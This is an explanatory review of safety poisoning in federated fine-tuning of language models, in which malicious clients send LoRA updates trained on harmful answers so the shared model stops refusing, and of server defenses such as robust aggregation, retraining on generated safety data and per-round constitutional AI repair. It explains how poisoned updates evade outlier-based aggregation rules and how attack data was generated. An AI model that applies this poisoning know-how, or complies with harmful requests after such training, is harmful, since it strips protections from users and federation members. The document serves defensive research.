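# Server-side defenses that restore safety after poisoned federated fine-tuning of language models

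## How does poisoned federated fine-tuning remove a model's safety, and what can the server do about it?

Federated fine-tuning lets many parties adapt one language model together without sharing their data. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own examples and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's weights. The server combines these changes and sends the result back for another round. Hospitals could improve a shared assistant this way without handing over patient records.

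The privacy that makes federated fine-tuning attractive also makes it vulnerable, because only the client sees what it trained on. Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, but further training can undo this. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that removed these refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 by fine-tuning on harmful examples. In safety poisoning, a handful of malicious clients can do the same to a federation's shared model. They send updates trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the merged model that every client receives stops refusing.

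### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) described the basic scheme for federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones and tablets in mind. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random subset of clients. Each client trains the model on local data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. They noted that clients still have to trust the server to some extent, but they treated corrupted updates from clients as beyond the scope of their work.

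A language model has billions of weights, too many to send back and forth every round. Most federated systems therefore train only a small add-on, the LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and add to a weight matrix $W_0$ the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with a rank $r$ far smaller than either $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. In the four models that Li and colleagues tested, the LoRA adapters made up 0.5% to 0.8% of all parameters. Training this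 small share is enough to teach a model medicine or to make it unsafe.

*Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (Noh and Baek, 2025) describes federated fine-tuning with adapters. The server gives every client the frozen model once. In each round, it sends out the current global adapter. The chosen clients train it on their private data and return their versions, which the server merges into the next global adapter.

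The standard merging rule is FedAvg, an average weighted by how much data each client has. In the form that Li and colleagues use for adapters it reads:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{m_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} m_j}\,\Delta\theta_{k,t}$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the adapter's parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the clients drawn in that round, $m_k$ for the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $\Delta\theta_{k,t}$ for the change client $k$ made. Three clients with 500 examples each count for a third each. (A server that cannot see the data would seem to have to take $m_k$ on the client's word. Experiments on safety poisoning usually give every client the same amount, which sets this problem aside.)

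There is a wrinkle in applying FedAvg to LoRA. The server normally averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products. If client $i$ has weight $p_i$, the merged adapter comes to

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i B_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j p_j A_j\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i p_j B_i A_j,$$

which contains, as *PreLort* (2026) points out, cross terms that pair one client's $B$ with another's $A$. No client ever trained those combinations. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds from round to round. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) offers a correction in which the server computes the true average of the products and adds the leftover difference to the frozen weights.

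A client's own product $B_iA_i$ enters the merge with weight $p_i^2$, so halving a suspicious client's weight cuts that product's contribution to a quarter, while the products that mix its matrices with honest ones shrink only by about half. Reducing a client's weight therefore controls its influence less precisely than the FedAvg formula suggests.

### What the attacker wants and can do

The usual threat model comes from *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which sorts training data into three kinds. Normal data pairs ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, aligned data pairs harmful instructions with harmless answers (typically refusals), and unaligned data pairs harmful instructions with harmful answers. Honest clients hold normal and aligned data, while a malicious client trains on unaligned data.

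The attacker wants a merged model that complies with harmful requests but otherwise behaves as usual, so a server that tests it only on ordinary questions will find nothing wrong. The attacker controls one or more clients and can train them on any data. Li and colleagues also assume that malicious clients follow the normal training procedure and cannot change the frozen weights, that most clients are honest, and that the server is honest. An attacker who tampers with the update directly, or who knows the defense and designs around it, is stronger than the one they assume.

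Attack data is easy to obtain. BeaverTails, a public safety-research dataset, has human labels marking which answers are unsafe, so an attacker can just keep those. Ye and colleagues also used an off-the-shelf model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to write both harmful questions and harmful answers for a dataset they called MaliciousGen. These two datasets recur in most of the experiments below. The honest clients in those experiments usually train on LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots.

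Two related problems fall outside this threat model. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients have the opposite aim and teach the shared model to refuse a topic they choose. Harmful data can also come from clients that aren't attackers. Noh and Baek gave each of 20 clients a dataset in which 30% of the answers were harmful, to imitate uncurated real conversations. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered harmlessly fell from 99.6% to 72.5%. Defenses that look for outlier clients don't help in this case, because every client has the same share of harmful answers.

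### How often the attacker gets in

The common test setup has 10 clients, 3 of them malicious, and the server draws 3 at random in each round. At least one malicious client takes part in 71% of rounds (85 of the 120 possible draws), malicious clients form the majority in 18% (22 of 120), and all three clients are malicious in 0.8% (1 of 120).

Over 100 rounds of training, malicious clients supply an average of 30% of what the server merges, but their share varies from round to round. The server can expect them to be a majority in about 18 rounds, and there is a 57% chance that at least one round is wholly malicious. Any rule that relies on most of the updates in a round being honest will therefore fail in nearly one round out of five.

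Li and colleagues instead have all 15 clients take part in every round. With 3 malicious clients, the honest ones are therefore always in the majority, 12 to 3. Their results help show whether unlucky draws of clients are to blame when a defense fails.

### How researchers measure the damage

Most of the studies give the merged model the harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and score its answers in several ways. The Rule score is the percentage of answers that contain a refusal phrase, and the MD-Judge score is the percentage that a trained classifier judges safe. Some studies add RM, the average score from a reward model trained to predict human ratings, which is usually negative in these experiments. Higher is safer on all three measures. Li and colleagues use AdvBench and a second set, JailbreakBench, but report the attack success rate instead. This is the percentage of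 harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, as judged by an OpenAI model, so lower is safer.

Studies usually measure helpfulness by MT-1, the first-turn score on the MT-Bench test, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. The grading model differs between studies, so MT-1 scores are comparable only within one study. Li and colleagues measure helpfulness by accuracy on medical exam questions (MedQA) and mathematics problems (MetaMathQA).

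Ye and colleagues tested the attack with honest clients training on LMSYS-Chat and malicious ones on BeaverTails. The share of answers containing a refusal phrase (the Rule score) fell from 82.88% to 49.81%, and the share that the MD-Judge classifier rated safe fell from 66.15% to 25.96%. The MT-1 score barely changed, from 4.19 to 4.14. After the attack, at least 23.85% of answers contained a refusal phrase but were still rated unsafe.

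This experiment started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, not the chat version that Meta had trained for safety. The unattacked model had therefore learned to refuse largely from the honest clients, and the attack kept it from learning this properly. Li and colleagues tested the removal of existing safety more directly, using four models that already had safety training. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was under 4%. With malicious clients present and LoRA adapters, it passed 70% by round 20 in most cases. In another run, the malicious clients left after the first few rounds, but the honest training that followed hardly lowered the rate, so further training on honest data does not seem to undo the attack.

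A small share of malicious clients can remove much of a model's safety. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) varied that share on Llama 3.1 8B. The Rule score fell from 90.77 with no malicious clients to 60.77 with two out of ten, then more slowly to 51.73 with three and 43.27 with four. In a similar test by Ye and colleagues, on WildChat and BeaverTails, one malicious client out of ten lowered the score from 79.04 to 54.81, even though the server selects any given client in only three rounds out of ten.

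### Why robust aggregation rules seldom suffice

Federated learning researchers had developed defenses against malicious clients before language models. Their robust aggregation rules replace the plain average of client updates with something less sensitive to outliers. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) briefly defines several. Median and Trimmed Mean work on each parameter separately and discard the extreme values. Norm-bounding caps the length of every update. Krum keeps the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. DnC uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction along which the updates differ most, and removes the outliers along it. FoolsGold, Residual, FLAME, LASA and ClippedClustering use variations of reweighting, filtering or clustering.

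All of these defenses need a malicious update to look different from an honest one. In an image classifier it does, because an attacker who relabels cats as dogs pushes the model in one direction while honest clients push it in another. Ye and colleagues argue that safety poisoning lacks this conflict. An honest client teaches the model to explain directly and in detail how to make a sandwich, and a malicious client teaches it to explain how to make a bomb the same way. Both push the model toward full answers with no refusal. When they compared the updates of ten clients by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two updates, honest and malicious clients did not form separate clusters, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

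The argument is right about what these rules measure, but it does not show that the updates are indistinguishable. A classifier that Tao and colleagues trained on labelled examples can tell the updates apart using only the adapter weights. Overall distances and angles mostly fail to capture this difference.

A simpler obstacle is the small number of clients in each round. Krum compares each update with its $U - m - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $U$ is the number of clients in the round and $m$ is the largest number that could be malicious. With three clients, one of them malicious, that number is zero. Multi-Krum keeps $c$ updates subject to $U - c > 2m + 2$, which no $c$ can satisfy when $U$ is 3. The server also has to know $m$ beforehand, as *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) notes, and a real server has no obvious way to learn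 it. The common test setup therefore puts these two rules at a particular disadvantage, and their scores in it are a poor guide to how they could perform with fifty clients in a round.

In tests by Ye and colleagues, existing defenses fell well short of restoring safety, though some helped more than the "at most 4%" improvement the paper reports. With WildChat and MaliciousGen, DnC raised the Rule score by 15 points, from 30.58 to 45.58, and Median and Krum raised it by 8 to 10. The best gain on MD-Judge was 5.8 points, from DnC in a test with 100 clients. But DnC's Rule score of 45.58 was still far below the unattacked model's 79.04, and its MD-Judge score on the same WildChat and MaliciousGen data was only 9.04.

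The newest check, *Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), trained Llama 3.1 8B on four safety-related tasks in sequence with the same 10 clients, of which 3 were malicious and 3 were drawn each round. After the fourth task, the average Rule score was 53.79 with plain averaging, 57.58 with LASA and 59.33 with FLAME. The table lists these scores with the earlier results. All are Rule scores with three malicious clients out of ten.

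| Study | Model | Honest and malicious data | No attack | FedAvg | Best older rule | Worst older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 82.88 | 49.81 | DnC, 55.96 | Trimmed Mean, 45.96 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | WildChat, MaliciousGen | 79.04 | 30.58 | DnC, 45.58 | FoolsGold, 30.78 |
| Tao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 90.77 | 51.73 | LASA, 61.73 | Trimmed Mean, 51.54 |
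| Tao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | WildChat, MaliciousGen | 82.31 | 48.08 | Trimmed Mean, 48.65 | FLAME, 35.77 |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 97.69 | 60.77 | DnC, 80.58 | Trimmed Mean, 60.38 |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat, MaliciousGen | 97.69 | 55.58 | FLAME, 73.85 | Residual, 54.23 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Four tasks in sequence | not given | 53.79 | FLAME, 59.33 | LASA, 57.58 |

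The older rules look best in the Qwen2.5-7B rows. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, DnC recovered just over half of the lost safety, though helpfulness fell (MT-1 dropped from 5.15 to 4.58). With WildChat and MaliciousGen, it recovered about two fifths. Multi-Krum and FLAME gave double-digit gains on all four combinations of data, so these rules can work. But a server has to choose its rule in advance, and a rule that works well for one model can make another less safe. FLAME was the best rule in the last Qwen2.5-7B row, but on the same data it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety score from 48.08 to 35.77. The tables also don't show how much results varied over repeated runs, so differences of two or three points mean little.

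Li and colleagues come closest to showing when these aggregation rules fail. With 3 malicious clients and 12 honest ones, and all the honest clients training on medical questions, plain averaging gave an attack success rate of 83.5% on AdvBench. DnC cut it to 1.0% and ClippedClustering to 0.0%, which is as good as the untouched model. When the honest clients all trained on mathematics instead, ClippedClustering still held the rate to 3.0%, but DnC gave 85.5%, much worse than the 49.5% under plain averaging. With six honest clients on medicine and six on mathematics, both rules failed, with rates of 81.0% for ClippedClustering and 82.5% for DnC. Median and a related rule, GeoMed, helped little in any of the three settings.

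Random client selection cannot explain this, because every client took part in every round. More likely, honest clients from two domains differ from one another about as much as they differ from the attackers, so the rule has no single honest group to compare updates against. It may then discard honest updates. Dropping three honest clients from a total of fifteen clients raises the malicious share from 20% to 25%, which may be why DnC did worse than no defense on mathematics. Mixed domains are probably the normal case, because federations exist to pool data that differs from client to client.

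### Where the server can act

The server's first chance to act is before the clients train. Noh and Baek had the server prepare a safety filter, which each client runs over its own data to remove harmful examples. This raised the share of harmless answers in their federation from 72.5% to 81.2%. The filter works well enough when clients have harmful data by accident, but a malicious client can choose not to run it.

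Before merging the clients' updates, the server can screen each one. It can examine the adapter's weights, or load the adapter into the model and check the model's activations or its answers to test prompts. It can then drop the clients that fail. Alternatively, it can keep every client and, during the merge, multiply each one's share by a security factor, a number from 0 to 1 that falls as suspicion rises. If nearly every client in a round looks suspicious, the server can skip the round and keep the old adapter.

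After merging the clients' updates, the server can repair the model without identifying which clients poisoned it. It can either edit the merged weights or realign the model by training it further on safety data. In the version of realignment that Ye and colleagues propose, the server can generate this data itself.

Screening and reweighting require the server to see each client's update separately, and to recognise clients from one round to the next if it accumulates evidence against them over time. McMahan and colleagues considered it a privacy advantage that averaging needs no such knowledge, and suggested that clients could send updates through an anonymising network. A server that repairs the model after the merge can keep clients anonymous, because it works only on the merged adapter.

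## Can the server restore safety by retraining the merged model on data it generates?

By the scores researchers have used so far, the server can largely restore safety if an unpoisoned outside model writes the retraining data. In one test by Ye and colleagues, the attacked model gave safe answers to 12.31% of harmful requests, according to the MD-Judge classifier. Retraining on an outside model's data raised this to 82.12%. The figure reached 57.69% when the poisoned model wrote its own safety data, and 17.50% when the server used an existing dataset.

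After the last round of federated training, the server trains the merged LoRA adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of good behavior, without trying to find the attackers. Ye and colleagues recommend this defense as a final step before releasing a federated model.

The repair's 500 steps are a lot of training by the standards of these experiments. In each of the 100 rounds, each chosen client takes 10 steps, so the shared adapter goes through 1,000 steps in sequence, and the repair adds 50% more. If the server keeps the clients' batch size of 16, the model sees each of the 1,000 examples eight times.

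### From a dangerous question to a training example

The server needs harmful instructions paired with harmless answers to teach the model to refuse. It also needs ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals could easily learn to refuse everything. Ye and colleagues don't give the proportions of the two.

To make refusal examples, the server first asks a language model for ten questions that a malicious user might ask to get dangerous information. In the paper's example, one of these is how to hack into someone's phone. The server then gives the same model that question, adds the reminder "The previous question is dangerous and should not be answered directly," and asks for a safe response. The model replies that hacking into someone's phone is illegal.

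The server then stores the question and the safe answer without the reminder. The model needed the reminder to produce that answer, and training on the pair teaches it to answer the same way without one.

The server generates ordinary examples without such help. It requests ten practical questions a curious user might ask, such as how to convert 200 US dollars to euros. The model answers that this depends on the current exchange rate, and the server adds the question and answer to the training set unchanged. The server repeats both prompts until it has enough questions. At ten questions per request, 1,000 examples take at least 100 requests for questions and another 1,000 for answers.

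An attacker can use almost the same method. To build the MaliciousGen attack data, Ye and colleagues replaced the reminder with an instruction to answer "directly without considering the consequences". They also used the same generated harmful questions for the attack data and the defense data. This could have made the defense look more effective than it would be in practice, because the server may have trained the model to refuse the same questions the attackers used, and a real server could not rely on that overlap. But retraining on the outside model's data worked at least as well against BeaverTails, whose questions come from elsewhere, so the overlap probably made little difference.

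A more serious weakness is that the pipeline never checks whether the supposedly safe answers are safe. This may not matter much if an unpoisoned model generates them, but a poisoned model could add some harmful answers to the safety data.

### Three sources of data

Ye and colleagues compare three sources of training data, with higher levels using less outside help. In Level 1, the server samples both kinds of examples from an existing dataset. In Level 2, an outside model (here Mistral-7B-Instruct) writes them. In Level 3, which they call self-alignment, the merged model writes all the examples itself, even though the attack has already damaged it.

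The experiments use the common setup of 10 clients, 3 of them malicious, and the pretrained Llama 2 7B. Each client holds 500 examples. The table gives MD-Judge scores for safety and MT-1 scores for helpfulness.

| Honest and malicious data | Score | No attack | Attacked | Existing dataset (Level 1) | Outside model (Level 2) | Poisoned model (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | MD-Judge | 66.15 | 25.96 | 44.23 | 84.23 | 72.88 |
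| | MT-1 | 4.19 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.23 | 3.73 |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | MD-Judge | 43.27 | 12.31 | 17.50 | 82.12 | 57.69 |
| | MT-1 | 4.75 | 4.54 | 4.85 | 4.33 | 4.39 |
| LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | MD-Judge | 66.15 | 11.35 | 34.32 | 83.08 | 72.69 |
| | MT-1 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.18 | 3.89 |
| WildChat, MaliciousGen | MD-Judge | 43.27 | 5.78 | 13.27 | 72.50 | 62.12 |
| | MT-1 | 4.75 | 4.40 | 4.61 | 4.13 | 4.33 |

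With WildChat and BeaverTails, the attacked model answered 64 of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests safely. Retraining raised the count to 91 with the existing dataset, 300 with self-written data and 427 with the outside model's data, which still left 93 unsafe answers.

The outside model's data and the self-written data both took the model past its unattacked score in all four tests. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the unattacked model was never very safe. It had only the honest clients' chat logs to learn refusals from, so the retraining supplied safety examples that the federation had lacked all along. The Rule score, which counts refusal phrases, is less flattering. On that measure, the outside model's data beat the unattacked model in only one test of four, and self-written data in none. (How well either score reflects real safety is a separate question.)

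Ye and colleagues also retrained a WildChat model that nobody had attacked, which helps show how much of the damage survives each repair. After retraining on the outside model's data, the unattacked model scored 74.62 on MD-Judge and the two attacked ones scored 82.12 and 72.50, so no damage from the attack was visible. With self-written data, the score was 69.62 without an attack but 57.69 and 62.12 after one, so some of the damage carried over into the data. This damage is clearer in the Rule score, which was 88.08 without an attack but 51.54 and 58.08 after one.

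### Why the existing dataset did so little

Retraining on the existing dataset left the model between its attacked and unattacked scores in every test, on both Rule and MD-Judge. It recovered a little over two fifths of the lost MD-Judge score when the honest clients had LMSYS-Chat data, and about a fifth when they had WildChat data. It did not help the unattacked model, whose MD-Judge score fell from 43.27 to 41.35.

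The most likely explanation is that the examples were no safer than the honest clients' own data. Training on them would then be like training a little longer on honest data, which can only partly restore an attacked model's safety. Ye and colleagues never name the dataset, so this is hard to check. The dataset could also have contained too few refusals, or refusals to the wrong kinds of questions.

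Existing data can work much better than this. Li and colleagues tested it at the end of the run in which honest training failed to undo an attack. Three malicious clients had pushed the attack success rate as high as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench within five rounds. In the last few rounds, only three "alignment clients" took part, training on CAI-Conversation-Harmless, a public dataset of AI-written conversations made to teach harmlessness. The attack success rate fell below 10%, close to its starting level, but the models lost some accuracy on their tasks.

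Besides the choice of data, two differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Li and colleagues used chat models that already had safety training, so the retraining only had to restore safety the models had once learned. They also used a learning rate of 0.001, 20 times the starting rate in the federated training by Ye and colleagues. Level 1 did poorly with one unnamed dataset in one setup, so it may still work for a server with access to a good public safety dataset.

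### How a poisoned model can write safe answers

Surprisingly, retraining an attacked model on data it generated can make it safer. With WildChat and MaliciousGen, MD-Judge rated 94% of the attacked model's answers unsafe, but retraining on its own generated data raised the model's safety score from 5.78 to 62.12.

A plausible explanation is that the attack changes how the model responds to a harmful request but does little to its ability to recognise one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in a model's internal activations. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction could make the model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing how the model represented the request.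 Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely affected their internal representation of harmfulness. If the same holds for a poisoned federated model, the reminder can draw on the model's remaining ability to recognise harmful requests.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) developed this idea further outside federated learning. They worked with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering and can lose some of their safety when developers train them to reason. Their method resembles Level 3. They tell the model that the following prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect its reasoning and answer. For harmless prompts, they collect answers without this instruction. Before training, they use a separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to discard every answer it labels unsafe, a check that Ye and colleagues leave out.

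On Qwen3-8B, this cut the safety average from 19.57% to 4.50%. The average combines the rates of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of needless refusals on a fourth, so lower is better. Average accuracy on mathematics and science questions rose from 76.08% to 78.42%.

Lee and colleagues also tried generating the data without the refusal instruction, and the safety average was 21.3%, slightly worse than doing nothing. But they also changed the filter for this version, sampling five answers per prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time, so the remaining prompts are mostly ones the model already handles well. The test shows that removing the instruction fails with this filter, but not how well it would work with a less strict one.

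The all-five rule would discard almost every prompt if the model were poisoned. If the model gave a safe answer to each request 12.31% of the time, about three prompts in 100,000 would survive. A server that kept any single safe answer would need about eight attempts per question, which is practical. So a server with a good classifier could probably manage without the reminder, though it would need more samples. When the reminder is used, the classifier catches the cases where it doesn't work.

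### Is a model's own data better than a teacher's?

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical argument for letting a model write its own safety data. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the model's probability distribution over answers, and let $\alpha$ be the total probability of answers that the safety filter accepts. Let $p^+$ be the same distribution restricted to accepted answers and rescaled to add up to one. Now take any training data that contains only accepted answers, with distribution $r$. Its distance from the model's current behavior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is

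$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

This follows because $p = \alpha p^+$ for every accepted answer. The first term is the same whatever data the server picks. The second is zero only when $r = p^+$, meaning the data consists of the model's own safe answers in their natural proportions. Training on data from any other source would change the model more than safety requires.

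The first term also roughly shows how much harder a poisoned model is to repair. For a prompt that the model answers safely 66% of the time, $-\log\alpha$ is about 0.4, compared with about 2.1 for a prompt it answers safely 12% of the time. Choosing better data can't reduce this term.

The reminder changes which safe answers the model tends to give, and so moves the data away from $p^+$. Lee and colleagues prove that self-written data still stays closer to the model, on average, than a teacher's data does, as long as this distortion is smaller than the teacher's own mismatch. Someone has to check that this condition holds, and even then a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee a better model.

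The experiments mostly support using self-written data, with exceptions. Training Qwen3-1.7B on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size lowered its reasoning accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. However, STAR-1, a dataset written with the help of a larger teacher model, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B safer than its own data did (a safety average of 13.59% against 19.09%, where lower is safer), though reasoning accuracy was about three points lower.

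The federated results only partly fit the theory that self-written data should disturb helpfulness less than the outside model's data. With WildChat, self-written data gave MT-1 scores 0.06 and 0.20 points higher than the outside model's data, but with LMSYS-Chat the scores were 0.50 and 0.29 points lower. One reason may be that staying close to a weak model has little benefit. The federated Llama 2 had learned to follow instructions from at most 5,000 examples, some of them malicious, and Mistral-7B-Instruct probably wrote better answers.

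Lee and colleagues also warn that their method depends on earlier safety training and may fail on a model that never had any. The Llama 2 in the federated tests started with none, so it could only have learned to write safe answers from pretraining and the honest clients. This may partly explain why retraining on self-written data scored 10 to 24 points lower on MD-Judge than retraining on the outside model's data. I expect that starting from a chat model and filtering what it writes would close some of that gap, but Ye and colleagues tested neither change.

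### What happens when the setup changes

Most of the further tests by Ye and colleagues used the outside model's data, and the repair held up in all of them.

The number of attackers made little difference to safety after retraining. With WildChat and BeaverTails, Ye and colleagues raised the malicious share from one client in ten to four in ten. The Rule score under plain averaging fell from 54.81 to 34.04, while the score after retraining was 75.77 with one malicious client, 74.23 with two, 82.12 with three and 77.69 with four. The retrained scores follow no trend, and their eight-point spread gives a rough idea of how much results vary for reasons unrelated to the attack. The main results come from the setting with three malicious clients, which happened to give the highest Rule score.

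Larger federations didn't weaken the repair either. With 50 clients, 30% of them malicious, retraining raised the MD-Judge score from 11.35 to 80.77. With 100 clients, the score rose from 9.42 to 82.12. This makes sense, since the server retrains a single merged adapter no matter how many clients contributed to it.

There is less evidence for models other than Llama 2. The first version of the paper covered only Llama 2, which Ye and colleagues listed as a limitation, and the published version adds Mistral-7B. On Mistral-7B, the attack cut the Rule score from 89.81 to 45.77, and retraining raised it to 89.04. But the outside model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, belongs to the same family as the model under repair, which may have made its data unusually easy to learn from. Tao and colleagues repeated the attack on newer models but did not include retraining among the defenses they compared. The closest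 thing to an independent check is still the experiment by Li and colleagues, which used different data and a different procedure.

For a test on programming, each honest client held 250 examples from LMSYS-Chat and 250 from CodeAlpaca, a set of coding exercises, while the malicious clients used MaliciousGen. Retraining on the outside model's data raised the MD-Judge score from 7.50 to 87.88, about twice the unattacked score of 42.12. The retrained model solved 17.68% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, compared with 14.63% under attack and 17.07% with no attack. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these figures correspond to 29, 24 and 28 solved problems, which is enough to rule out a collapse in coding skill but not a modest loss.

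Ye and colleagues also retrained models that the server had merged with robust aggregation rules instead of plain averaging. Retraining raised their MD-Judge scores from between 23.65 and 27.88 to between 82.31 and 88.08. Plain averaging followed by retraining gave 84.23, near the middle of the retrained models' range. FoolsGold gave the best result after retraining, although it had slightly lowered safety when used alone. A server that plans to retrain therefore seems to gain little from a robust rule, at least in this test.

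### Where helpfulness falls

The paper calls the loss of helpfulness insignificant, which is fair for some rows of the table but understates the loss in others. The largest drop came from self-written data with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, where MT-1 fell from 4.14 to 3.73. With MaliciousGen in place of BeaverTails, it fell from 4.19 to 3.89.

The number of training steps may explain part of this. Ye and colleagues tried between 100 and 500 steps with self-written data. In all four combinations of data, 400 steps gave the highest MT-1, but their main results use 500. Safety improved at every setting. With WildChat and BeaverTails, the lowest MD-Judge score was 41.73, which is 29 points above the attacked model. A server could therefore stop earlier and keep much of the safety benefit, but it would need its own helpfulness test to decide when to stop.

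With the outside model's data, the losses appear only when the honest clients have WildChat. In those cases, MT-1 was 0.21 and 0.27 lower than the attacked model's score, and 0.42 and 0.62 lower than that of a model trained without attackers. The attack accounts for some of the larger drop, but retraining on the same kind of data also lowered MT-1 from 4.75 to 4.24 when there was no attack.

Small differences in MT-1 deserve little weight, though a half-point difference is harder to dismiss. The paper reports the same combination of plain averaging and retraining in two tables, with identical Rule and MD-Judge scores but MT-1 scores of 4.23 and 4.14.

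Retraining seems to pull the model toward the quality of the new data, in helpfulness as well as in safety, which may explain the lost half point. With Llama 2 and plain averaging, the model's MT-1 ranged from 3.86 to 4.75 across the tests before retraining, and from 4.11 to 4.34 after retraining on the outside model's data. Retraining improved the weaker models but made the stronger ones worse. It may therefore overwrite some of what the model learned from the honest clients.

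The generated data can't replace federated training. When Ye and colleagues trained a fresh Llama 2 on one client's data plus the generated examples, it became safer but less helpful than with the client's data alone. The examples worked better when used to repair a model after federated training.

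## When should the server retrain, and what does the repair cost?

A single repair after the last round can make the finished model much safer. Repairing after every round could also protect clients during training, but it may require more computing from the server. When Noh and Baek repaired after every round, the repairs took 160 minutes of computing and the federated training took 140. On either schedule, retraining can also make the model somewhat worse at other tasks.

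Ye and colleagues repair the model once, just before release. Until then, every client receives the poisoned adapter, trains on top of it and may already be using it. In tests by Li and colleagues, the attack success rate reached 57% within five rounds, so clients could be running an unsafe model for most of the training. A federation that keeps learning from new data may have no final round after which to make the repair.

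### A short repair in every round

Noh and Baek repair the merged model at the end of each round, before the server sends it out again. They use constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model corrects its own answers according to written principles. Their main principle is not to give harmful answers.

Each training example takes three turns of conversation. The model first gives a harmful answer to a provocative question. It is then prompted to criticise that answer, and finally to write a better one using the criticism.

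Training on these examples has two stages. In the first, the model learns to give the revised answer directly when it sees the question. The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the harmful answer as well. For a question $x$ with revised answer $y_w$ and harmful answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

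Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the revised answer becomes more likely relative to the harmful one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the reference copy.

Noh and Baek tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 20 clients, 5 of which took part in each of 50 rounds. The AdvBench column, like the Rule score, counts refusal phrases. In HHH, the model picks the safer of two answers, so guessing would score about 50.

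| Model | AdvBench | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6 | 60.0 | 6.8 |
| Federated training, no repair | 72.5 | 49.3 | 2.7 |
| Repair in every round | 96.2 | 57.3 | 5.8 |
| Repair in every round, plus client-side filter | 96.3 | 63.7 | 6.1 |

The repair cut the number of AdvBench requests that the model failed to refuse from 143 to 20, out of 520. The client-side filter added almost nothing to this score, which is convenient, because malicious clients can ignore such filters. (The same goes for the filter that Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, designed for clients who don't know that their data is harmful.)

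The safety repair more than doubled the helpfulness score, probably because training on the clients' data had badly damaged the model's general ability. That data consisted entirely of answers to sensitive questions. A language model wrote the revised answers, so training on them may have pulled the model back toward its original way of answering. A federation whose clients hold useful data shouldn't expect the same gain.

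This experiment also had no hostile clients. Harmful examples made up 30% of every client's data, so they entered training at a steady rate. A short repair that can offset that steady harm may not be enough when malicious clients happen to dominate a round.

The main reason to repair every round is to keep the model safe during training, but Noh and Baek report scores only for the finished model. They also drew the repair data from the same collection of sensitive questions as the clients' data, and a real server would seldom have such a close match.

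### The computing bill

Each repair consists of 50 training steps and takes 3.2 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or 160 minutes over 50 rounds. A full pass through the repair data takes 80 minutes, so doing one every round would take 4,000 minutes, or nearly three days. The shorter repair takes 96% less time.

The comparison with 140 minutes of federated training understates the server's share of the work. Those 140 minutes were spent simulating training that real clients would do on their own machines, while the server would have to do all the repairs itself.

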